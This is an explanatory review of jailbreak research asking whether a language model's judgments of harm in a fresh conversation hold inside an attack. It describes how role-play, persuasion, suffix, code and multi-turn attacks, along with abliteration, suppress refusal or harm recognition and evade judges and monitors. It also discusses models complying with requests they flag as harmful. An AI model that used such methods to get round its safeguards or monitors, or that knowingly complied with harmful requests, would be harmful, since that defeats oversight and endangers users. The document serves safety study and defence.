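# Whether a language model's harm judgments made outside an attack carry over into it

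## What is the difference between judging harm outside an attack and inside it?

Companies train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Jailbreaks are inputs built to make a model give help that it would refuse if asked plainly. To find out why a jailbreak works, researchers often show the same material to the same model in a new conversation and ask whether it is harmful. Concluding from a "yes" that the model knew about the harm during the attack and helped anyway assumes that a judgment it makes outside the attack also holds inside it.

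A model states its judgment of harm when it is asked to classify a request, but when it is asked to fulfill the request, an observer sees only a refusal or an answer and has to infer whether the model judged the request harmful. Suppose the request is for instructions for making an illegal weapon. If someone quotes it and asks the model to sort messages into safe and unsafe, the model will probably write "unsafe". If a user types it as a plain question, a well-trained model will normally refuse. Many models answer, however, when an attacker puts the request inside a role-play in which the model is an intelligence analyst with a briefing to finish. The request can also come after twenty turns of conversation that began with the history of a war and gradually drifted toward weapons.

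Role-play, one of several kinds of attack, leaves the request in plain view and surrounds it with a wrapper made up of a persona, a scenario and rules for the response. Persuasion and rewriting attacks rephrase the request so that it sounds legitimate. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, often gibberish to a human reader, that an optimization program has picked to make the model more likely to accept the request. Obfuscation attacks hide the request in another format, such as a piece of computer code to complete. Multi-turn attacks spread it over a conversation. In every kind of attack, the attack context is everything the model has read before it answers, including any wrapper, earlier turns or suffix.

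### How earlier text changes what the model computes

A chat model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first formats the conversation with a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the answer should start. The model therefore receives each message as part of one long sequence that also contains any earlier turns and these markers.

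For each token the model computes a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers, and it updates that vector at every layer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update as

$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(x_t)$$

where *t* is the token's place in the sequence and *ℓ* is the layer. The attention term (Attn) brings in information from tokens 1 to *t*. The other term (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) transforms the state of that one token. Nothing after position *t* enters the sum.

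The model's weights are the same in every conversation, but a token's hidden state depends on the text before it. A role-play scenario placed before the request can therefore change the hidden states of the request's own tokens. A suffix comes after the request, so it doesn't change those states. It can affect only the tokens that follow, including the template tokens that the model processes last before it answers.

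Earlier text can change how a model represents the same harmful answer, as Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They studied Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that opens with harmless-looking questions and builds on the model's own replies. They took the final harmful answer from a successful attack and fed it back to the model twice, once after the whole conversation and once after a direct request for the same thing. In a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks, the model's internal states for the answer tokens lay mostly among the harmless examples after the conversation, and shifted toward the harmful ones after the direct request. The experiment shows that this can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often, because Bullwinkel and colleagues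 studied only five conversations in depth, all written by hand.

### Recognition, refusal and how to read them

A model recognizes harm when it treats a request or an answer as harmful, whether or not it refuses. Refusal is the act of declining. An observer can score refusal from the text alone, and many studies do so crudely. Zhao and colleagues, for example, search each response for stock phrases of apology. Recognition is harder to measure, because the experimenter must either ask the model or look for signs of recognition in its hidden states.

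One way to look is to compute a direction. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, set out the usual recipe. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, average each set, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length one:

$$v = \mathrm{normalize}\left(\bar{h}_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\mathrm{harmless}}\right)$$

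A new prompt's harmfulness score is then how far its hidden state extends along the harmfulness direction *v*. Researchers find a refusal direction by contrasting the hidden states associated with refusing and accepting. Zhao and colleagues found that this direction differs from the harmfulness direction, so a weak refusal signal does not by itself mean that the model missed the harm. The other tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to predict a property such as harmfulness from the hidden states.

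Both tools depend on the examples used to build them. Chua and colleagues built their prompt-side directions from 300 plain harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on single exchanges. A researcher who applies either tool to a twenty-turn attack is extrapolating. The tool may also detect the topic of a request or the style of a wrapper instead of harm. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, guard against this by pairing every harmful request with one that has the same topic, grammatical form and requested output but a harmless aim. They put both requests into the same wrapper and compare the model's states.

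### The inference and its missing step

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of the reasoning at issue in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 jailbreak prompts from ReNeLLM, a method that rewrites a harmful request and nests it inside another task. When they asked the model to judge the prompts, it correctly flagged 84%. When they let it respond, it withstood 8%. The model therefore flagged but failed to withstand at least 76% of the prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under an attack called DeepInception, the figures were 100% and 34%. The question in the title presupposes that the model had the knowledge when it failed to use it.

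Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In a fresh conversation, the model labels request x harmful.
2. Under attack a, the model complies with x.
3. Therefore the model recognized x as harmful under attack a, and complied anyway.

Let J(x, c) be 1 if the model judges item x harmful after reading context c, and 0 if it does not. The test in step 1 shows that J(x, fresh) = 1, where "fresh" is a separate context, but the conclusion requires J(x, a) = 1, where a is the attack. Step 2 reports only behavior, and the model's compliance is compatible with either value of J(x, a). The conclusion therefore depends on an unstated premise, J(x, a) = J(x, fresh). This is the carry-over assumption, that the model judges an item the same way inside the attack as in a separate context. It is an empirical claim about a particular model, request and attack, and it could easily hold for suffixes and fail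 for persuasion.

A correct verdict in a fresh conversation shows that a model can recognize a harmful request, but the model may not use that ability during an attack. Similarly, a proofreader checking a letter for spelling may miss a threat that she would have caught at once if asked to look for threats. There is still some reason to expect the judgment to carry over, since the weights are the same in both contexts and, in many attacks, so is the wording of the request. A correct verdict also rules out the simplest explanation of a jailbreak, which is that the model doesn't know this kind of request is harmful.

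Asking a model for a verdict adds to its context, and Ding and colleagues measured the effect. They projected the final-layer hidden state at each prompt's last token onto two dimensions. Jailbreak prompts lay toward the harmless side, but when an instruction to judge safety was added, the same kinds of prompts moved back toward the harmful side in all three models tested. The researchers also deleted tokens one at a time to see which ones influenced the output. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the overlap between the fifteen most influential tokens and the original harmful request was 0.33 when the model was judging and 0.16 when it was answering.

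This is good evidence that the two contexts leave the model in different states, but weaker evidence that recognition of harm disappears under attack. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal signals dominate at the last token before the answer, so the movement may reflect readiness to refuse more than any judgment about harm. A model writing a story will also rely on the words that describe the story, whatever else it has registered. J(x, a) therefore remains unknown for these prompts, and the 76% cannot be treated as the share of cases in which the model recognized the harm and complied.

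### Three explanations of compliance

Suppose the model judges x harmful in a fresh context, so J(x, fresh) = 1, but complies under attack a. It may not have recognized the harm during the attack, so J(x, a) = 0 and nothing triggered a refusal. It may have recognized the harm, but the harm signal never reached whatever computation produces refusals. Or the signal may have pushed toward refusal, but something else in the context pushed harder.

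*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, traced jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. The first, competing objectives, is the older name for outweighing. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other, for instance by telling the model to avoid the phrases that usually begin a refusal. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a milder case, in which the user claims an educational or research purpose for the request. The second failure, mismatched generalization, arises because a model acquires its abilities from far more varied text than its safety training covers. This fits absent recognition, but it fits a broken link equally well, since the model's recognition of harm might generalize to a strange format even if its habit of refusing does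 not.

Current evidence differs by attack. Chua and colleagues found that successful persona prompts left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed refusal, while prompts from an automatic rewriting method pushed the harmfulness signal below zero. For role-play, Chowdhury and colleagues report that the contrast between harmful and matched benign requests is still present at the request but fades where the answer begins. The evidence on long conversations conflicts. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each turn keeps the model in a harmless region, whereas Husieva and Alvarez (2026) found in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that harmful and benign conversations became easier to tell apart over successive turns.

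If the instrument is sound, a high harmfulness reading alongside a low refusal reading rules out the possibility that the model failed to recognize the harm. The recognition may still have been outweighed, or its link to refusal may be broken. Strengthening the harm signal should help distinguish these explanations, because a strong enough signal should restore refusal if recognition was outweighed but change very little if the link is broken.

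The explanations also call for different repairs. A defense that acts only when the model recognizes harm won't trigger if that recognition is absent. Circuit breakers, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful content, held unseen single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%, but 54.2% of Bullwinkel and colleagues' automated Crescendo attacks succeeded against them. Monitors that read recognition directly have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues built one from the harmfulness signal of Llama-2-7B, and it caught every successful suffix attack but only 41.6% of the persuasion attacks, which in some cases make the request register as harmless. Where recognition is absent, the model has to be taught it, presumably by safety training on the contexts in which it goes missing.

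When a model recognizes that a request is harmful but doesn't refuse it, the model needs training that links recognition to refusal, not more training on what counts as harmful. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions activate together, which cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5-7B. They linked the directions on the answer's tokens as well as the prompt's, because some attacks entirely suppress the model's recognition that the prompt is harmful, so the prompt's tokens carry no harmfulness signal to link to refusal.

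When a model recognizes harm but gives more weight to being helpful, its priorities need to change, and that tends to have drawbacks. Ding and colleagues compared several defenses, including an instruction to rank safety above helpfulness. This instruction lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks on Qwen2.5 from 67% to 5%, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 72% to 61%.

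Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, tried to show directly that the right remedy depends on the type of failure. They made models comply by changing the weights, which jailbreaks leave alone, so their cases are only an analogy for jailbreaks. When asked, models trained by rewarding harmful answers still called harmful requests violations, while models trained to imitate harmful answers largely stopped doing so. An instruction to reflect on safety before answering then lowered the rewarded Qwen model's harmfulness score from 5.00 to 1.00 on a five-point scale, but the imitating Qwen model's only from 4.8 to 4.1. In Llama the drops were similar, from 5.00 to 2.70 for the rewarded model and from 4.9 to 2.5 for the imitating one. Kabir and Tiganj describe the imitating models as barely sensitive to reflection, which fits their Qwen results but seems inconsistent with their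 Llama results.

Reminders of this sort, including the instruction to put safety first, are also limited as evidence because they add text to the attack context. If the model then refuses, the reminder may have led it to act on a recognition of harm it already had, or may have produced that recognition. The refusal is therefore evidence about J(x, a + reminder) and leaves J(x, a) as uncertain as before.

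## What do tests in a separate context measure?

Unlike a safety reminder, a separate-context test leaves the attack unchanged and asks the model about harm in a new conversation. Researchers differ widely in what they show the model there. Two studies can both report that a model recognized the harm, even if one showed it a single plain sentence and the other showed it the full attack.

### What the fresh conversation contains

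| What the model receives | What drops out | What can still sway the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bare request | Wrapper, suffix, earlier turns, assigned role, the task of answering | The wording of the request and of the question about it |
| The full attack prompt, quoted as material to classify | The task of answering; the role becomes part of a quotation | Everything the attacker wrote, including signs that the text is a jailbreak |
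| The answer alone | The request, the attack and any earlier turns | The format and tone that the attack gave the answer |
| The whole transcript | The task of answering | The attack, and the model's own compliance |
| A question about what the model would do | The task of answering and, usually, the attack | Whatever the model has learned about how assistants behave |

Testing a model on the bare request, without the attack, shows whether it considers that kind of request harmful. But in a multi-turn attack, the user may never state the harmful request in full, so the researcher has to write it. The researcher's version is likely to be blunter than anything in the conversation.

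When the full attack prompt is quoted in a separate context, the model has to classify the attacker's instructions, such as an order to speak as an intelligence analyst, instead of obeying them. The quoted text can still influence the model's judgment. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) examined models that rate the safety of other models' outputs. Small changes that left an output just as harmful could add as much as 0.24 to the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed, and attacks aimed at the judge could make it classify 100% of outputs as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews related failures, including judges that gave more weight to politeness and formatting than to safety. An ordinary jailbreak is designed to change the model's answer, so it probably affects a judge's verdict less than an attack built for the judge.

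Leakage can also push the verdict toward "unsafe". Many jailbreaks are recognizable by their form, so a model may flag one because of its odd nested tasks, whatever request it contains. Matched benign requests, the control that Chowdhury and colleagues use, would reveal this.

Judging an answer without its prompt began as a defense. In *LLM Self Defense*, Helbling, Phute and colleagues (2023) proposed asking a second model, or a second copy of the same one, whether each answer was harmful. They reasoned that an adversarial prompt would have less influence over a judge that never read it. On 20 harmful and 20 harmless answers, Claude was 97.5% accurate and GPT-3.5 was 95% accurate. Llama 2 gave no verdict on 17 of the 40, so its accuracy was 80.9% if those answers were counted as judged harmful and 60.9% if they were left out.

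The paper's subtitle claims that models "know they are being tricked", but no model in the experiment was tricked or judged its own answers. An uncensored version of Vicuna, which needed no jailbreak, wrote the answers, and other models judged them. All four judges missed the same harmful answer, a tutorial on manipulating people. They never saw the request, which was plainly harmful, and the answer read much like ordinary advice about flattery and empathy.

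Ding and colleagues later tested this defense on real jailbreaks. Each model judged its own answers, and an apology replaced any answer it flagged. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the defense cut the success rate of ReNeLLM, the rewriting method behind their 500-prompt test, from 100% to 40%. It cut the success rate of CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code to complete, only from 100% to 82%, and the final answers still averaged 4.10 out of 5 for harmfulness. The judge had not read the attack in either case, but the attack presumably still affected its judgment through the answer, because harmful instructions laid out as code look like code. The size of this effect depends on the model, since with Llama-3.1-8B the defense cut CodeAttack's success rate from 100% to 26%.

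*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) describes giving the evaluator both the user's input and the model's output as the most informative setting and the one that takes the most compute. The evaluator then also receives any adversarial suffix in the input. The suffixes in that work were optimized against the model writing the answer, so any effect on the evaluator would be a side effect. A model that judges its own transcript also sees that it complied, which raises the separate question of whether models judge their own answers leniently.

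### Predicting a refusal

A researcher can ask a model whether it would refuse a request instead of whether the request is harmful. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) put 300 requests to four models, ranging from safe educational questions to clearly harmful requests. Each model predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Predictions were right 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

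Accuracy mixes two things, the ability to tell the cases apart and a general lean toward predicting refusal. Gondil separates them with a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted refusal, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it had predicted refusal. The function *z* converts each proportion into a score on the normal curve. Llama's *d′* was 3.29, compared with 2.40 for GPT-5.2, even though Llama's predictions were less accurate. Llama could distinguish requests it would refuse from those it would answer, but it predicted refusal far too often. On requests that it almost always answered, its predictions were right only 68.7% of the time.

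A model's verdict in a separate context can differ from its behavior even without a jailbreak, which makes the verdict a doubtful guide to what happens during an attack. Gondil's requests had no wrapper, suffix or earlier turns, yet the models, including Llama, predicted refusals that they didn't carry out. Claude Sonnet 4 made 60 errors of this kind and 3 of the opposite kind. Its error rate was highest on requests that Gondil had graded "likely harmful", at 20.7%, compared with 9.0% on borderline requests. Gondil suggests that the model recognizes the harm in these requests but refuses only at a higher level of harm than its predictions imply. A gap between verdict and behavior under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the same measurement on plain requests.

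Predicting refusal is also a different task from judging harm. A model could predict that it will refuse a harmless question about explosives simply because assistants often refuse such questions. Gondil also points out that a fresh conversation may be unrealistic, since models in use often have a conversation history.

### Judging and answering the same attack prompts

Ding and colleagues quoted the full attack prompt in their 500-prompt test, so the models judged and answered the same text. They took the classification instruction from the earlier ReNeLLM paper and had GPT use it to decide whether the answers were harmful. The five models flagged 67% to 100% of the prompts and answered 8% to 53% safely. Llama-3.1-70B flagged more prompts than the 8B version (92% compared with 67%) but answered fewer safely (35% compared with 53%).

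All 500 prompts were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%, as Qwen2.5-72B did. The score shows that Qwen2.5-72B didn't miss these attacks when asked about them, but not whether it was responding to the harm or to the wrapper.

*SDGO* (2025) reports the same result for Qwen2.5-72B, which flagged 100% of the attacks as harmful but defended against 21%. It also describes a method that uses a model's own verdicts to train its answers by reinforcement learning. This method doesn't depend on the assumption that harm judgments carry over into an attack, since the training could improve safety either by teaching the model to recognize the harm or by linking recognition to refusal.

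The word-deletion test by Ding and colleagues needs similar care. They call what it measures attention, but it is different from the attention weights inside the model. They compute the overlap with the original request as a share of the request's own words:

$$\mathrm{AOR} = \frac{|T_{\text{top 15}} \cap T_{\text{request}}|}{|T_{\text{request}}|}$$

The overlap doubled in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 when the models switched from answering to judging, but in Llama 3.1 it rose only from 0.21 to 0.30. These figures are averages over two attacks that leave the request's wording intact, because without that wording there would be nothing to match.

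In one example, the influential words included "summarize" and "create" when the model was answering, and "stealing", "hacking" and "cannot" when it was judging. "Cannot" apparently comes from the judging instruction. For this analysis the researchers seem to have used SAGE, their own defense, which tells the model to check each request for harm and gives it a refusal that begins "I cannot assist with this request because". If so, the judging model was preparing a refusal that had to give a reason, which would by itself make the words for the crime more influential.

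The researchers also tested Gemma 2 with only part of SAGE, keeping the instruction to analyze the request but dropping the rule about refusing. Attacks then succeeded 87% of the time, up from 0% with both parts. The researchers concluded that a model's ability to judge harm does not by itself produce safe answers. However, they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. For CodeAttack, 86% of answers counted as successes, but most did little or no harm. GPT-4o rated the same answers 1.16 on average, on a scale where 1 means completely harmless. ReNeLLM supports the conclusion better, with 88% of answers counted as successes and an average rating of 2.94.

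### What a difference of averages can count

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GRANDGUARD*, turned the comparison of judging with answering into a single number. Their subject is risk to older people who use chatbots, and their prompts are everyday requests with no jailbreak involved, such as how to fix a ceiling light alone in the dark. They gave ten models 500 prompts that they had labeled unsafe for an older user. In one setting the model classified the prompt without answering it, and in the other it answered. The gap is then

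$$\Delta = PA - RS$$

where *PA*, prompt awareness, is the share of prompts that the model flagged, and *RS*, response safety, is the share of its answers that were safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 95.2% and answered 45.0% safely, a gap of 50.2 points. GPT-5.1's gap was 19.6 points.

It is tempting to read such a gap as the share of cases in which the model knew about the risk and went ahead anyway. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 prompts and answers 50 safely. The other 50 answers are unsafe. Only 20 prompts went unflagged, so at least 30 of the unsafe answers must belong to flagged prompts. All 50 might. The share both flagged and answered unsafely therefore lies between 30% and 50%, and the difference of averages, 30 points, is merely the lowest value it can take. In general, if *K* is that share,

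$$\max(0,\ PA - RS)\ \le\ K\ \le\ \min(PA,\ 1 - RS)$$

The difference is smaller than *K* because the model answers some prompts safely despite failing to flag them. If *M* is the share of such prompts, then *PA* − *RS* = *K* − *M*, so each one cancels a prompt that the researcher wanted to count.

Ding and colleagues also recorded the outcome for each prompt, so their data show how much the averages conceal.

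| Model | Flagged | Answered safely | Range for *K* from the averages | *K* as counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 14–47% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57–65% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 76–84% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62–63% | 62.6% |

When a model flags nearly every prompt, its average rates of flagging and safe answering are enough to work out how many prompts it flagged and then answered unsafely. They aren't enough for Llama-3.1-8B. Its flagging rate is 14 points higher than its safe-answer rate, but it flagged and then unsafely answered 26.4% of the prompts, almost twice as many, because it also answered 12.6% safely without having flagged them.

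Fan and colleagues published only averages, and some of their gaps leave wide uncertainty about how often a model unsafely answered prompts it had flagged. Grok 4.1 flagged 42.2% of prompts and answered 39.2% safely, a gap of 3 points. The share it both flagged and answered unsafely could be anywhere from 3.0% to 42.2%, so the small gap doesn't establish that its judgments and behavior agree. Negative gaps are just as hard to interpret, because they can result from a high rate of safe answers, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (89.8%), or a low rate of flagging, as with GPT-4.1 mini (8.4%).

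The gap also compares results judged by different standards. The models flagged prompts under their own guidelines, while the researchers counted an answer as safe only if it both mentioned the risk to an older person and avoided enabling the harm. Of all Gemini's answers, 39.6% failed one of these tests and 15.4% failed both. If only the double failures counted as unsafe, its gap would shrink from 50.2 points to 10.6. The measured level of awareness also depended on what the fresh conversation contained. When the models saw the prompt together with their own answer, Gemini reported a violation in 40.2% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 21.6%, about a third of the 63.6% Maverick had flagged from the prompts alone.

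Fan and colleagues conclude that many models already have the relevant knowledge and need help activating it. In their system, a separate safeguard model identifies the risk and puts written guidance before the prompt. This raised Maverick's rate of safe answers from 28.2% to 82.4%. But it also raised GPT-4.1 mini's from 22.6% to 72.0%, although that model had shown almost no awareness to activate. Guidance that names the risk can evidently supply the recognition itself, as a safety reminder can.

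A carefully paired experiment removes the uncertainty about *K* by counting prompt by prompt. But the flag still comes from a fresh conversation, so even Llama-3.1-8B's 26.4% does not measure how often the model knowingly complied.

### When the attack is in the weights

A fresh conversation takes away a wrapper or a suffix, but it can't take away a change to the model itself. Kabir and Tiganj, who made models comply by altering their weights, could therefore question the attacked model while the attack was still in force. Besides the models rewarded for harmful answers and those trained to imitate them, they tested models altered by abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusal. Abliteration first finds a refusal direction *r* by contrasting hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. It then replaces selected weight matrices *W* with

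$$W' = (I - rr^{\top})W$$

so that those parts of the model can no longer write anything along *r*. All three methods brought harmful compliance close to the top of the scale in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

For the self-audit, each model rated how far a harmful request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. Kabir and Tiganj turned each rating into a multiple-choice question and took the score from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, so they got a score even if the model rambled or ignored the format.

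The rewarded models rated the requests about as severely as the original models did, on all three questions and in both families. The imitating models' ratings fell sharply. Abliteration lowered ratings partway in Qwen but left them near the maximum in Llama. The abliterated Llama rated requests as ones that a safe assistant should refuse, but complied with them when asked directly. We would expect this if recognition and refusal are partly separate, as Zhao and colleagues' two directions suggest.

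The collapse in the imitating models is harder to interpret, because the training damaged much more than their judgment of harm. The imitating Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76.9 to 2.4. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Llama fell from 60.3 to 23.6 and Qwen from 68.9 to 24.9. A model this damaged may fail the audit because it can no longer use a rating scale. The learning rate was also a hundred times higher for imitation than for reward, and Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that this may account for part of the damage.

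General questions about the model's own conduct gave less useful results than questions about particular requests. The altered Qwen models mostly rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests, but they complied with nearly all of them. Several altered Llama models correctly reported that they were more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests, but the unaltered Llama reported the same thing.

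For the rewarded models, the self-audit comes closer to J(x, a) than any test of a prompt-based jailbreak in a fresh conversation, because the attack is present both when the model judges a request and when it answers one. But judging and answering are still different tasks. The reward training scored only replies to direct requests, so it may have changed how the model processes a request it is about to answer without changing its multiple-choice judgments. The hidden states offer some evidence against a drastic change. On harmful prompts, the rewarded models stayed close to the originals in the early layers and diverged mainly in the later ones. Kabir and Tiganj caution that such similarity scores are descriptive and can't establish by themselves that a model's representation of safety has survived.

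## Where inside the model can harm recognition be read during an attack?

A researcher can record hidden states while the model processes the attack, without starting a fresh conversation or adding a question that might change the result. But it is hard to know which hidden states to use. A 400-token jailbreak produces more than 12,000 of them in a 32-layer model, and a harm signal that is strong in one can be absent from another. Some studies seem to disagree about whether jailbreaks keep a model from recognizing harm, but they measured hidden states at different tokens.

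### The end of the message and the start of the answer

Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's message with the last token of the chat template, the answer-start position, after which the model begins to write. Attention can bring information about the whole request to either token, because both come at or after the end of the request. Very little separates them; in Llama 3, it is a marker that closes the user's message and a short header that opens the assistant's turn.

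When the researchers deleted those few template tokens, three models refused plain harmful requests less often. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B. Because the requests themselves had not changed, the researchers suspected that the refusal signal forms mainly at the template tokens and that the end of the message encodes something else, perhaps harmfulness.

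To test this, they needed harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They first averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and, separately, those of accepted harmless requests, which gave two cluster centers for each token position and layer. These two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the centers alone can't show which one a position represents. An accepted harmful request should lie near the refused harmful ones if hidden states at that position group by harmfulness, and near the accepted harmless ones if they group by refusal.

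The mismatched prompts mostly grouped by harm at the end of the message. They grouped by refusal at the answer-start position, though in Llama 2 only in the later layers. The researchers also tried the neighboring tokens, but the last token of the message was the only one where both kinds of mismatched prompt grouped by harm in all three models.

The refused harmless requests are the more convincing half of this evidence. They come from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as one about how to "strangle" options, a kind of financial trade. At the end of the message, the hidden states for these questions did not fall among those for the harmful requests, as they would have if they registered only the alarming words. The accepted harmful requests are harder to interpret. Many came from a different dataset, because the models refuse almost everything in the two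 that supplied the refused requests. Models may accept them partly because they are milder, in which case their hidden states at the answer-start position could reflect a weaker harm signal as well as a missing refusal signal.

### A direction and a score

Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction from the two centers at the end of the message, and the refusal direction from the two at the start of the answer. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. For comparison, the hidden states of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests averaged −0.14.

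To summarize a prompt in one number, they defined what they call the model's belief of harmfulness:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h_{\mathrm{end}}^{\ell},\ \mu_{\mathrm{harmful}}^{\ell,\,\mathrm{end}}\right) - \cos\left(h_{\mathrm{end}}^{\ell},\ \mu_{\mathrm{harmless}}^{\ell,\,\mathrm{end}}\right)\right]$$

Here *h* is the prompt's hidden state at the end of the message, *μ* is a cluster center and *L* is the number of layers. The belief of refusal, Δ<sub>refuse</sub>, uses the answer-start position and the centers for refused and accepted requests. If a prompt's hidden state has a similarity of 0.70 to the harmful center and 0.62 to the harmless one at every layer, the score is 0.08, and the prompt counts as harmful because the score is above zero. Zhao and colleagues chose zero as the threshold because it is simple to interpret, since a score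 above zero means the state is closer to the harmful center. They acknowledge that the clusters probably overlap and that the best threshold may lie elsewhere. Because the score is averaged over layers, a strong signal in the middle of the model can also be canceled by an opposite one near the end.

The word "belief" overstates what is a measure of resemblance to a set of examples. The main reason to think it reflects more than resemblance is that changing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers about whether a prompt could cause harm, while the refusal direction had little effect on those answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts also made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction, which suggests that recognition leads to refusal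 less reliably in some models than in others, even without an attack.

The examples still matter, because these models represent different kinds of harm differently. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. A low score for a prompt can therefore mean that the examples didn't cover its kind of harm. The Qwen2 score flagged 21.5% of the sexual content in an OpenAI moderation dataset, and 94.1% after the researchers added a small number of examples from the same source to the harmful center.

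### What successful jailbreaks do to the scores

Zhao and colleagues then computed both scores for prompts that had jailbroken the models. These prompts used optimized suffixes, persuasive rewrites, or ready-made templates that place the request in a persona or scenario. Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. In some cases, though, persuasive rewrites made the harmfulness score negative.

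The monitor built from this harmfulness score flags any prompt that scores above zero, so its detection rate for each type of attack is the share of that attack's prompts that scored above zero.

| Model | Suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Each row covers only the prompts that successfully attacked that model, so the rates for different models come from different sets of prompts. Even so, the result for templates doesn't generalize across models. Every successful template attack registered as harmful in both Llama models, but nearly half did not in Qwen2.

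A more serious limitation is that the test included no benign requests inside the same attacks. A monitor that flagged any gibberish or elaborate persona would also catch 100% of suffix or template attacks, respectively. The researchers checked the monitor on harmless XSTest questions that each model had refused, but these are short, plain questions that look nothing like a jailbreak. The monitor correctly classified 100% of them as harmless for Llama 2, 78.5% for Llama 3 and 91.6% for Qwen2.

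The monitor's results on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots, better show how it treats unfamiliar text. With Llama 2, it classified only 35.3% of the safe messages correctly and called almost two thirds of them harmful. A monitor that labels so much safe text harmful could catch every suffix and template attack without recognizing much about the requests inside them. With Llama 3 and Qwen2, it classified 83.5% and 80.1% of the safe messages correctly, so its high detection rates for suffix attacks on those models are harder to dismiss. However, ToxicChat doesn't test how the monitor classifies a harmless request with an adversarial suffix attached.

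The low scores under persuasion raise a different problem, because persuasion rewrites the request and the new version may ask for something milder. One example in the paper begins as a demand for a strategy to hack a government database. The persuasive version describes a hypothetical breach as an exercise for defenders and asks for attention to preventive measures. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, flagged none of the persuasion prompts that worked on Llama 2, 6.8% of those that worked on Llama 3 and 17.8% of those that worked on Qwen2.

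So a judge outside the attack usually considers these prompts harmless too. Whether the judgment carries over then depends on whether we mean the judgment of the original blunt request or of the full persuasive prompt. A model would probably call the blunt request harmful in a fresh conversation, so the low score during the attack looks like a loss of recognition. But it may well call the full prompt harmless in a fresh conversation, which would match the low score. Llama Guard isn't the attacked model, so its verdicts are only suggestive, but they illustrate why a negative harmfulness score alone isn't enough to conclude that carry-over has failed.

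### Personas, rewriting and code

Chua and colleagues took readings at the same two positions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for three attacks. DAN gives the model a persona with no rules, PAIR uses another language model to keep rewriting the request until the target model complies, and CodeAttack is the code-completion attack that Ding and colleagues also used. In layer 27 of Llama, successful DAN prompts activated the harmfulness direction and suppressed the refusal direction. Successful PAIR prompts did the reverse, and CodeAttack suppressed both, which put its prompts close to benign ones.

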